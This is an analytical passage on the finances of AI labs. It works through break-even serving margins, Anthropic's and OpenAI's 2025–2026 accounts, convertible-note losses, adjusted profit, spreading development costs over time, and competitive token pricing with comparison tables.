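In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei also described how a lab could develop models every year and still make a profit. In his example, the lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for inference. The inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes $50 billion. More generally, revenue covers the compute bill if the serving margin is at least as large as the share of compute spending that goes to development. With an even split, a lab needs a 50% margin to cover compute, and a higher one to cover salaries and other costs as well.

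A fast-growing lab will struggle to spend as much compute on developing its next models as it will later spend on serving them. Suppose its total compute will triple by next year, when it will use half to serve customers. That half is 1.5 times all the compute it has now, so the lab couldn't match it with its present chips even if it stopped serving customers altogether. It would have to rent more, perhaps by serving customers from cloud companies' chips at a lower margin and keeping more of its own for research.

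The formula with *r* and *g* also gives the margin such a lab would need. Suppose it spends $1 on development for every $1 it will spend on serving next year. At a serving margin *m*, each dollar of serving cost produces *m* ÷ (1 − *m*) dollars of profit, which is *r*. The yearly growth of the compute bill is *g*. The second column below shows the margin at which *r* equals *g*. The third shows the margin needed if the lab spends only 50 cents on development per dollar of next year's serving cost.

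| Growth in compute each year | Margin needed at $1 | Margin needed at 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% |
| 2 times | 67% | 50% |
| 3 times | 75% | 60% |
| 4 times | 80% | 67% |

The margin in Amodei's example is 67%, which is enough to keep a lab profitable if its compute doubles each year, but not if it triples. With tripling, the lab would spend $150 billion on development instead of $50 billion, and its $50 billion profit would become a $50 billion loss.

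Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that OpenAI's compute spending is roughly tripling each year and Anthropic's is roughly quadrupling. OpenAI's 33% margin for 2025 was far below the margin required in either column. Anthropic's estimated margin of 70% to 85% in 2026 is above the 67% in the last column, but could be above or below the 80% in the other. Consistent with this estimate, Parekh reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, the first in the six quarters shown in its prospectus.

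It is probably too strict to assume that Anthropic spends a full dollar on development for each dollar of future serving cost. The company spent about $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025. If serving took just under a third of its compute bill in 2026, serving cost about $6 billion in the first nine months alone. Anthropic may not have planned this gap, since its revenue grew so quickly, but its development spending did not have to match the serving bill that followed.

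Patel objected that a lab expecting fast progress should put more than half of its compute into research and accept the loss. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns. Raising research's share of compute from 50% to 70% would give researchers only 1.4 times as much, and the extra $20 billion might do more good spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. This argument favors a ratio closer to 50 cents than to a dollar. The argument is less convincing if a small lead in capability brings in many more customers, because the return on research then depends on what rivals spend.

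Amodei also expects compute growth to slow, because compute can't keep tripling in an economy that might grow by 10% to 20% a year, even with advanced AI. If compute grew by 20% a year, a lab that spent a dollar on development for each dollar of future serving cost would need a margin of only 55%. Patel doubted that the margins would last, because a lab can charge a premium only while its model is better than the alternatives. Amodei answered that the high cost of entry would leave only three or four companies, as in cloud computing, and that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do.

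The disagreement matters because *r* and *g* may fall together. If development spending grew more slowly, *g* would fall. But if the slowdown also let rivals catch up, customers would have less reason to pay a premium, and *r* would fall too. A lab would gain only if its costs fell by more than its earnings.

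## Judging the whole company over a year

A lab's yearly accounts set all of its revenue against all of its spending. An analyst doesn't have to decide which research belonged to GPT-5, or when that model's tenure ended, because each dollar of research counts once, in the year the lab spent it. Nor does the analyst need to know how the lab divided its chips between customers and researchers, since the accounts include the spending on both.

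The drawback is that spending and the revenue it produces can fall in different years. As in Amodei's example, a growing lab earns money from older models while paying for more expensive ones that have yet to earn anything. If the lab cut research, its accounts would improve immediately, while any loss of customers would show up months later.

### The serving margin a lab needs

Suppose a lab's operating costs come to *T*, of which *S* is serving cost. The lab breaks even when its revenue also equals *T*. After paying for serving it then has *T* − *S* left, so:

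break-even serving margin = (*T* − *S*) ÷ *T* = 1 − *S* ÷ *T*

The serving margin a lab needs to break even is one minus serving's share of its total costs. A lab that spends 30% of its costs on serving needs a margin of 70%, and one that spends half on serving needs 50%. The table compares two labs that each spend $10 billion a year and have a serving margin of 60%.

| $ billion | 30% serving share | 50% serving share |
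|---|---|---|
| Serving cost | 3 | 5 |
| All other costs | 7 | 5 |
| Break-even serving margin | 70% | 50% |
| Revenue at a 60% serving margin | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Operating result at that margin | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Both labs keep 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving, but only the second sells enough to cover its other costs. If serving makes up a share *s* of a lab's total costs and earns a margin *m*, the lab's revenue is *s* ÷ (1 − *m*) times its total costs. That multiple is 0.75 for the first lab and 1.25 for the second.

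The hypothetical lab from the earlier sections has revenue of $100 million and costs of $115 million, including $40 million for serving. The formula gives a break-even margin of 65%, while the first section gave 75%, because the two figures assume different ways of breaking even. If the lab raised its prices until revenue reached $115 million, and kept all its customers, it would have $75 million left after serving, or 65% of revenue. If it instead kept revenue at $100 million and cut its serving cost to $25 million, the same $75 million would be 75% of revenue. Cheaper serving therefore raises the break-even margin even as it brings the lab closer to breaking even, so an analyst needs to recalculate the margin whenever costs change.

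Putting the serving share of the compute bill into the formula is an easy mistake. For the hypothetical lab, this gives a margin of 47%, which would cover only compute. The lab's actual margin of 60% would then look comfortable, even though the lab loses $15 million a year.

### Anthropic's accounts by quarter

The accounts in Anthropic's first prospectus ended with June 2026. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company added the third quarter a week after the prospectus, in an amendment whose interim accounts are unaudited. The compute totals that Sacra takes from the amendment make it possible to track revenue per dollar of compute over seven quarters.

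| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute bill ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | 0.67 or 0.69 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 3.4 | 1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

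Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending was probably about 0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.56 in the second. Fortune (2026) gives revenue of $787 million for the second quarter, which leaves $376 million of the half-year's total for the first. These estimates assume that Anthropic spent two-fifths of the half-year's compute bill in the first quarter, which would fit the growth that followed.

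For the last quarter of 2025, Tully gives Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute as 67 cents and its efficiency ratio as 0.69, which should be the same number. Revenue for the quarter was $2.04 billion, so the compute bill was either $3.04 billion or $2.96 billion. The ratio for the previous quarter works out at 67.5 cents, so Tully may have taken the 67 cents from the wrong quarter, which would make 0.69 correct, but this is a guess. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion. Either way, Anthropic spent roughly $7.4 billion on compute in 2025, more than the $6.8 billion it had projected near the end of the year.

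A ratio above 1 means revenue covers the compute bill, but a lab has other costs too. To break even, it needs a ratio equal to its total costs divided by its compute bill. The next table gives this break-even ratio for each quarter of 2026, along with the operating result.

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs other than compute | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
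| Operating result | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Ratio needed to break even | 1.89 | 1.90 | 1.78 |

In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% while its compute bill grew by about 64%, and it made an operating profit of $974 million. In May, the company was telling investors to expect a smaller operating profit of $559 million, on revenue of $10.9 billion (Quartz, 2026).

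The newsletter Analytics Drift warned at the time that the forecast profit left out staff pay in shares, and that SpaceX, one of Anthropic's compute suppliers, was charging a reduced rate in May and June. The $974 million is what remained after share pay, so the first objection does not apply to it. The discount did make the quarter's costs lower than normal, but it would have had to be worth more than 17% of Anthropic's whole compute bill to account for all of the profit.

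Anthropic's compute bill grew by 78% in the third quarter, while its revenue grew by 47%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operating costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Anthropic blamed its $567 million loss mainly on $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

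The $5 billion that Deutscher (2026) calls a charge in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* was the full price of compute that Anthropic bought in the quarter, not a one-off penalty. The company would have paid much of it under long contracts too. Only the premium for buying at short notice explains the loss, and Anthropic hasn't published that amount. If the same chips would have cost 12% less under long contracts, the company would have broken even by using them. If the short-term price was one and a half times the long-term price, the premium was about $1.7 billion, and without it Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute would have been $2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter.

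Ignoring the premium altogether would be too generous. Deutscher says Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. A company whose revenue can more than double in three months will often misjudge demand that far ahead, so it may have to buy expensive compute again.

Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was $974 million whichever figure for its serving cost is right, so the disagreement about that cost matters little when judging the whole company. If Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on serving, its serving margin was 85% and its break-even margin was 84%. If it spent $3.1 billion, they were 73% and 71%.

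### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

Zitron published the main lines of OpenAI's audited accounts for two years.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 22% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 56% |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 17% |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 5% |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 33.98 | 100% |
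| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | |

*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) gives the same totals from the Financial Times and adds that revenue beat OpenAI's target. The company spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, down from $3.37 in 2024. Sales and marketing spending grew fastest, to about five times its 2024 level.

Based on the estimate of $8.8 billion for all inference, serving made up 26% of OpenAI's costs, so the company needed a serving margin of 74% to break even. Its actual margin was 33%. Cheaper serving alone could not have made up the difference, because OpenAI would still have lost about $12 billion if inference had cost nothing. Research and development alone cost $6 billion more than the company's revenue.

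About half of OpenAI's costs, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of that under research and development, and Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models. Epoch AI attributes less, about $8 billion, to OpenAI's research compute. Either research took a larger share of the compute bill than Epoch AI estimated, or the payments also covered other things.

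In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs came to $34.5 billion, nearly the same as OpenAI's for the whole of 2025.

| $ billion | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 33.2 |
| Total operating costs | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| Compute bill | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| Operating loss | 20.9 | 1.3 |
| Operating margin | −160% | −4% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 0.80 | 1.77 |
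| Ratio needed to break even | 2.08 | 1.83 |

The two companies' different ways of recording cloud sales make Anthropic's ratio look somewhat better, but they don't affect the operating loss.

The difference in dates matters more. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, a margin of about −180%. That was slightly worse than OpenAI's margin for the full year, yet Anthropic came close to breaking even within about twelve months. OpenAI's 2025 accounts therefore don't rule out a similar recovery.

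OpenAI does not yet appear to be heading for a profit in 2026. Its annualised revenue reached $40 billion in August, according to an internal message from its co-founder Greg Brockman reported in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). This is about twice the rate at the end of 2025. To break even on $40 billion, OpenAI would have to keep its yearly costs no more than 18% above their 2025 level. Its costs grew 2.7-fold in 2025, and its compute spending has been roughly tripling each year. Even if costs only doubled in 2026, OpenAI would lose $28 billion with a full year of revenue at the August rate.

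### Losses caused by a rising share price

Both companies reported net losses far larger than their operating losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, points out that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. But $72.4 billion of that came from convertible notes, and the operating loss was $693 million.

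A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion by issuing notes that convert into shares worth $1 billion. If the lab's value then triples, those shares are worth $3 billion. If the lab carries the notes at their current value, it has to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. When the lenders take their shares, the debt disappears. Existing shareholders lose out because they now own a smaller part of the company, but the lab has no less money for chips or salaries.

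The better such a company does, the larger its loss becomes. Mowshowitz dismisses Anthropic's first-half loss for this reason and says the notes have in effect already become shares. Investors seem to have agreed. They bought $81.3 billion of shares when the company went public in November, even though its net loss for the year had reached $104 billion by September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

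Changes in the value of notes and similar instruments account for $94.3 billion of that $104 billion, and the operating loss accounts for $1.3 billion. The remaining $8.5 billion also arose outside the company's operations. It is much larger than the operating loss, so an investor would have good reason to check the footnotes to the financial statements to see how much of it Anthropic paid in cash.

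OpenAI's accounts contain a similar item, a $41.55 billion loss in 2025 on convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). Zitron links this loss to OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. It brought the net loss to $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of that to other owners of its businesses, which left the $38.5 billion that Zitron reports as the company's loss.

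According to Zitron's headline, losses increased nearly eightfold in 2025. This is correct for the net loss after those deductions, which was $5.09 billion in 2024. OpenAI's operating loss grew 2.4-fold while its revenue grew 3.5-fold, so it lost less per dollar of revenue than the year before.

### What adjusted profit leaves out

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating income, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Its margin by this measure was −13% in the first quarter of 2026, 19% in the second and 15% in the third. The third quarter can therefore look like a heavy loss, a small loss or a good profit, depending on the measure used.

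| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Net result | −23.3 |
| Operating result | −0.6 |
| Operating result without donation matching | 1.4 |
| Adjusted operating income | 2.5 |
| Cash from operations | 2.7 |

Over the first nine months, adjusted income was about $5.4 billion higher than the operating result. Donation matching in the third quarter accounts for $2 billion of the difference. The other $3.4 billion, about 10% of revenue, was stock-based pay and any other donations.

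Leaving out share pay makes sense when judging whether a lab can pay its bills, because the lab hands over no cash. It makes less sense when judging whether the business is profitable. If a lab stopped giving its researchers shares, it would have to raise their salaries or lose some of them to rivals. Share pay is therefore part of the cost of developing models, and a profit figure that excludes it overstates how much customers contribute to that cost.

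The donation charge is easier to exclude, at least if Anthropic doesn't repeat it every year. Without it, the third quarter's operating margin would have been 8%, the same as the second quarter's. This comparison makes the third quarter look slightly too good if the second also included some donations. But it suggests that slower growth in other costs made up for most of the expensive compute. Costs other than compute and donation matching grew by only about 13%, while revenue grew by 47%.

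Cash flow can be higher or lower than profit. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, despite the operating loss. Share-based pay and other non-cash costs explain most of the difference, and the rest probably comes from timing, such as customers paying in advance.

Some companies and commentators also quote profit before training costs, which can make an unprofitable lab look healthy. In the first half of 2026, research accounted for more than half of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill. Excluding that compute would turn the $693 million operating loss into a profit of at least $3.8 billion. This figure roughly indicates what a lab could earn for a while if it stopped developing models, but a lab that keeps developing them has already spent that money.

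OpenAI fails even this easier test. Without any research and development, it would still have lost $1.7 billion in 2025, partly because it paid to serve free users, who brought in little revenue. A company that had stopped research could also have cut its marketing. Still, the result goes against the common belief that only training keeps OpenAI from making a profit.

### Spreading development costs over several years

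US accounting rules generally require companies to count research and development spending as an expense in the year it occurs. A lab that built a $1 billion office would spread the cost over decades, but if it spends $1 billion on a model, the whole amount usually reduces that year's profit. Since the model will earn most of its revenue later, there is a reasonable case for spreading its cost over the period when customers use it.

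If OpenAI spread each month's development spending over the following twelve months, about half of each year's spending would be charged in the next year. The 2025 charge would be half of the $19.18 billion spent in 2025 plus half of the $7.81 billion spent in 2024, or $13.5 billion. If OpenAI instead charged a third in the year of spending and a third in each of the next two years, the 2025 charge would be $9 billion plus a third of whatever it spent in 2023.

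| Treatment of development spending | Charge for 2025 ($ billion) | Operating loss for 2025 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 19.2 | 20.9 |
| Over the following twelve months | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Over three years | at least 9.0 | at least 10.7 |

OpenAI would have made a loss in 2025 no matter which periods its development spending was assigned to, because it lost money even before counting that spending. Anthropic, by contrast, had an operating loss of only $1.3 billion over nine months, and its research spending was growing quickly, so moving a modest part of that spending into later periods would have produced a profit.

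Spreading the cost helps only while spending grows. If OpenAI held its development spending at $19.2 billion a year after 2025, it would record an expense of $15.4 billion in 2026 and the full $19.2 billion in 2027 under the three-year method. Its cash spending would be the same under every method.

The right period depends on how long the spending stays useful, which outsiders can't observe. Three years may be fair for reusable research, but it seems too long for work on a single model such as GPT-5. Managers would be tempted to choose a long period, and a lab whose new model failed would suddenly have to write off all the costs it had postponed. Charging the full cost immediately makes a growing lab look worse than it is, but it leaves less room for optimistic assumptions about how long models stay useful.

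Anthropic's accounts are about to change because, according to Tully, the company is starting to buy chips for some data centres, after renting nearly everything until now. A company records rent as a cost when it uses the compute, but it spreads the price of equipment it buys over several years. If Anthropic bought $10 billion of chips and spread the price over five years, it would record $2 billion a year as a cost, although it would pay the full $10 billion at the start.

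Revenue per dollar of compute could then rise without any real improvement, and the company could report a profit in a year when it was using up cash. Free cash flow, cash from operations minus spending on equipment and buildings, subtracts the full price of the chips when Anthropic pays it. Free cash flow was about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings in those six months, so the two measures had hardly begun to diverge.

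### Testing Zitron's case against Anthropic

Ed Zitron has long argued that AI services are ruinously expensive to run. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, published on his site Where's Your Ed At, draws on sources who knew Anthropic's Amazon bills. He reported that the company had paid Amazon's cloud business $2.66 billion in 2025 up to September, more than Anthropic's estimated revenue.

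The prospectus supports his claim. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was $2.545 billion, so the Amazon bill was about 105% of revenue. Anthropic's finances were worse than his figures implied. It spent $4.381 billion on compute from all suppliers, or $1.72 for every dollar of revenue, so it was not close to profitability in 2025.

According to the headings in daily.dev's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, he also claimed that these costs rose in line with Anthropic's revenue and consumed most of it. This matters more for the future, because a lab whose costs always grow as fast as its sales cannot become profitable by growing. The later accounts contradict him on this. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, revenue grew 13-fold and the compute bill 4.3-fold. If compute had kept pace with revenue, it would have cost about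 $57 billion in 2026 instead of the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent.

His argument is stronger for the third quarter. Compared with the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Compute rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, again more than half. Some of the extra spending was the premium for short-term contracts and some was research, so serving extra customers didn't necessarily cost 80 cents per dollar of revenue. But if the next few quarters looked the same, Anthropic would struggle to earn a steady profit.

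His figures for 2025 are also limited because a cloud bill combines serving with research. If enough of the bill was for training, Anthropic could have paid Amazon more than it earned and still made money on every request. So although the Amazon figures were good evidence that the company was losing money, they were poor evidence that its products cost more to run than customers paid.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, considers Anthropic profitable, citing the $3.9 billion of cash its operations produced in the first half of 2026. This view predates the amended filing and is a little too favourable. Anthropic has had one quarter of operating profit, and it lost $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026 after counting share-based pay and donations.

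Anthropic has also used more cash than it has produced since its founding, as PitchBook (2026) noted before the prospectus came out. By Mowshowitz's count, though, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money to build a business with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

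## Working out what prices have to cover

A lab needs enough revenue to cover its costs, but customers who dislike its prices can buy from a rival. Marginal-cost pricing means charging what one more unit costs to produce, which for a lab is roughly the cost of serving another million tokens. Full-cost pricing adds a share of the lab's other costs, including development. Competition between similar models pushes prices towards marginal cost, and a lab that charges only marginal cost has nothing left from those sales to fund developing its next model.

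### An example with two labs

Suppose labs A and B have each spent $400 million developing equally good models. Serving either model costs $2 per million tokens, and customers will buy 100 trillion tokens over the next year, after which both models will be obsolete. If the labs split the market equally, each sells 50 trillion tokens and has to earn $8 per million above the serving cost to recover its $400 million. The full-cost price is therefore $10 per million tokens.

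That price is hard to keep. If A cuts its price to $9 and every customer switches to it, A earns $700 million after serving costs instead of $400 million. B would rather charge $8 than have no customers, and the cuts can continue until both labs charge about $2. At that price, each lab covers the cost of serving requests but recovers none of its development spending.

Suppose A's model is better, and customers will pay up to $6 more per million tokens for it than for B's. B can't charge less than $2 without losing money on each sale, so A can charge just under $8 and keep every customer.

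| Situation | A's profit after serving ($ million) | A's result after development ($ million) | B's result after development ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality, both charge $10 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Same quality, both charge $2 | 0 | −400 | −400 |
| A's model worth $6 more all year | 600 | 200 | −400 |
| A's model worth $3 more all year | 300 | −100 | −400 |
| A's model worth $6 more for six months | 300 | −100 | −400 |

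To recover its development cost, A needs a lead worth $4 per million tokens all year, or a $6 lead that lasts eight months.

Real competition is less severe, because some customers stay with their current lab when a rival cuts its price. A chip shortage also helps keep prices up. If each lab could supply only 50 million units, neither would gain by undercutting the other, since it couldn't serve the extra customers.

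### When a model is worth training

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, a paper about how service firms use AI, give the condition under which a supplier trains a model at all:

(price − serving cost) × expected lifetime usage ≥ training cost

Price and serving cost are per unit of usage. Usage in later years counts for less, because money received later is worth less. The condition is an assumption of their model, based on the economist Paul Romer's work on how the owner of a new design recovers its cost. The condition resembles the earlier test of whether GPT-5 paid for itself, but uses what the lab expects before training.

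A lab that expects a $6 lead all year should train, because it expects to earn $600 million from a model that costs $400 million to train. If both labs expect identical models and a price of $2, neither should train, because they would earn nothing toward the cost of training however many tokens they sold.

A lab doesn't know whether it will lead. If it earns $600 million when it leads and nothing when it doesn't, it needs at least a two-thirds chance of leading to expect to break even. Two rivals can't both have that chance. If both train anyway, at least one is too optimistic or has another reason, such as keeping customers for a later model.

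Once a lab has trained a model, the money is sunk, and no pricing decision can recover it. Lab A earns most by charging just under $8 whether its model cost $400 million or $800 million. If it charged $12 because development had gone over budget, its customers would move to B. Development costs can still raise prices in the long run, because some labs may stop developing models and leave the others with less competition.

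### Whether expensive models cost more to use

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compared training costs with inference prices for 18 models. The estimated elasticity was 0.43, meaning that a model that cost 1% more to train had a price about 0.43% higher on average. At that rate, a model that cost twice as much to train would have a price about 35% higher.

The sample is too small to show much about the true relationship. Training cost accounted for only 22% of the variation in prices (R² = 0.22). The p-value was 0.05, so a result this strong would turn up about one time in twenty if there were no relationship. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.86, so doubling the training cost could go with anything from no change in price to a rise of about 80%. When Du used a method that allows for uneven scatter in the data, the p-value rose to 0.07.

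Even a precise estimate would not show that labs raise prices to recover training costs, because larger models usually cost more both to train and to run, and more capable ones attract customers who will pay more. A lab that spent ten times as much on training and sold ten times as many tokens could recover the whole cost without raising its price, so an elasticity below 1 does not establish Du's conclusion that labs pass on only part of their training costs.

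Du's data on price trends fit the two-lab example better. The price of models costing less than $0.50 per million input tokens halved about every 1.1 years, while prices above $5 followed no steady trend. This pattern would be expected if cheap models compete on cost and new leading models earn a premium. However, Du sorts models by price, so an expensive model that becomes cheap drops out of the expensive group, which makes prices in that group look steadier than they are.

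### Paying less per token and more per task

Newer models may use more tokens for the same task, so a customer's bill for that task rises if token use grows faster than the price per token falls.

In September 2026, Anthropic cut the price of reused input by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1 and left its other prices alone. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that the average task on its Intelligence Index cost $3.76, up from $3.14 with Fable 5. The cut saved about $1.40 per task, but at its highest effort setting the new model used around 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5.

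iGeeksBlog's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs* reports Anthropic's own estimate that typical work would cost about 25% less. The two results are compatible, because the $1.40 is 27% of what the task would have cost at the old prices. Customers could also avoid the increase. At the next effort setting down, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 per task and still scored higher than Fable 5.

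According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol but only about 60% more per task, because it used fewer tokens. It matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at less than half the cost per task, although both models cost $50 per million output tokens.

Total spending can also rise because customers give models more work. In *How Anthropic makes money*, Lauricella interviews PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes, who cites July figures from Vercel, which gives developers access to many models. The average price per token fell by 13.6%, the number of tokens rose by 59%, and spending rose by 37%. If the cost of serving a token stayed the same, a seller's profit after serving costs would have risen only if its margin after those costs had been above about 37%. The average price may have fallen partly because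 customers chose cheaper models.

The price gap between leading and cheap models is now very large. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* combines token prices by assuming that 70% of tokens are reused input, 20% new input and 10% output. The table applies the same mix to other models, using prices from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Woolf's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

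| Model | New input ($ per million) | Reused input ($ per million) | Output ($ per million) | Combined ($ per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 5.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 2.94 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | 1.47 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Meta's Muse Ember | – | – | – | 0.07 |

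Fable 5.2's tokens cost about 80 times as much as Muse Ember's, and the gap per task is probably similar. Muse Ember scores 36 on the Intelligence Index at $0.14 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports a score of 50 at $10.85 per task for Fable 5.1, apparently on the same version of the index. Fable 5.2's prices are 20% lower than Fable 5.1's, so if it used as many tokens, it would cost about $8.70 per task, or 62 times as much as Muse Ember.

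### Charging customers different prices

A lab can recover more of its development spending by charging several prices than by charging one. Suppose one group of customers would buy 40 million units at up to $12 each, another would buy 60 million at up to $4, and each unit costs $2 to serve. At a single price of $12, only the first group buys, and the lab earns $400 million after serving costs. At $4, both groups buy, and it earns $200 million. If it sells a premium model at $12 and a weaker one at $4, it earns $520 million, provided that the first group doesn't switch to the weaker model.

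PitchBook explains why some customers pay the premium: a failed attempt can cost much more than the tokens. Its formula is:

cost per completed task = (cost per attempt + cost of a failure × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success

PitchBook assumes that each failure wastes $17 of an employee's time. Claude Opus 4.8, at 60 cents an attempt and a 90% success rate, then costs $2.56 per completed task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, at about 13 cents and 75%, costs $5.83. On these assumptions, Anthropic could charge almost six times its current price for Opus before Muse Spark became cheaper per completed task. But the success rates are assumed rather than measured. Muse Spark would match Opus's current cost per completed task if it succeeded 87.6% of the time, so a rival can eliminate a large price premium by nearly matching a model's reliability.

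Labs also charge more for speed. Fast mode for Fable 5.2 costs twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI sells an even faster service. It also gives discounts of 30% to 40% on some work that can wait two to eight hours. Such discounts probably help a lab use chips that would otherwise be idle.

A lab can change the price subscribers pay per token without changing the monthly fee. Halving a usage limit doubles the price per token for anyone who uses the whole allowance. Anthropic included Fable 5 in paid plans for two weeks after launching it in June, and planned to charge separately for it after that until the company had enough capacity, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). By September, Max subscribers could spend half of their weekly limit on Fable models at no extra cost.

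Enterprise contracts can make revenue more predictable, which helps when a lab has to order compute more than a year ahead. Rolfes says businesses supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and that more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million a year as of April. He calls this revenue repeatable but "not necessarily contractual", so a lab can't count on all of it. He also expects labs to start charging per completed task, because companies have had trouble controlling bills based on usage. The lab would then pay for failed attempts and extra reasoning tokens, and keep the savings when a model became more efficient.

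Advertising brings in money from people who won't subscribe. OpenAI's free service cost about $4 billion to run in 2025. PitchBook counts roughly 900 million weekly users, including some who pay, so that is between $4 and $5 per user per year. Advertising would have to bring in that much before it contributed anything to development.

A lab can also accept less revenue now in exchange for data that could improve its next model. In *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs*, Tunguz reports that Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.3, but only $0.10 and $0.20 if customers let Meta train on their data.

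Cheaper models for routine work add revenue from customers who would never pay premium prices. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical work. The risk is that the cheaper model becomes good enough for everyone, including customers who would otherwise pay premium prices. Woolf considers Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.1, which cost 2.5 times as much when Opus 5.5 came out in September. Seven weeks later, Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with a stronger and cheaper model.

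### Price changes in 2026

Most of the year's price rises came from new models at the top of the range. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost twice as much as its Opus models, though Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes the company as promising a "lower overall cost per task". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September at 2.5 times the price of Sol. It has also announced that the price of its Ultrafast service for GPT-6.2 models will rise from three to six times the standard price in March 2027.

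Prices further down the range fell sharply.

| Date (2026) | Change | Old price, input and output ($ per million) | New price ($ per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 and 6 | 0.20 and 1.20 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | 5 and 30 | 4 and 20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI replaces Sol with GPT-6 Sol | 4 and 20 | 2 and 10 |
| 22 September | Anthropic replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 | 5 and 25 | 4 and 20 |
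| 9 November | Anthropic replaces Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 | 10 and 50 | 8 and 40 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that the company was passing efficiency gains on to customers. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut its own serving cost by 20% and made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if these gains are separate, together they would lower the cost by only about 30%, far less than Luna's 80% price cut. Either OpenAI made much larger savings on Luna or it accepted a lower margin. It had a reason to accept a lower margin, since Luna at its old price would have been worse value than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to an OpenAI chart that Woolf reproduces. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

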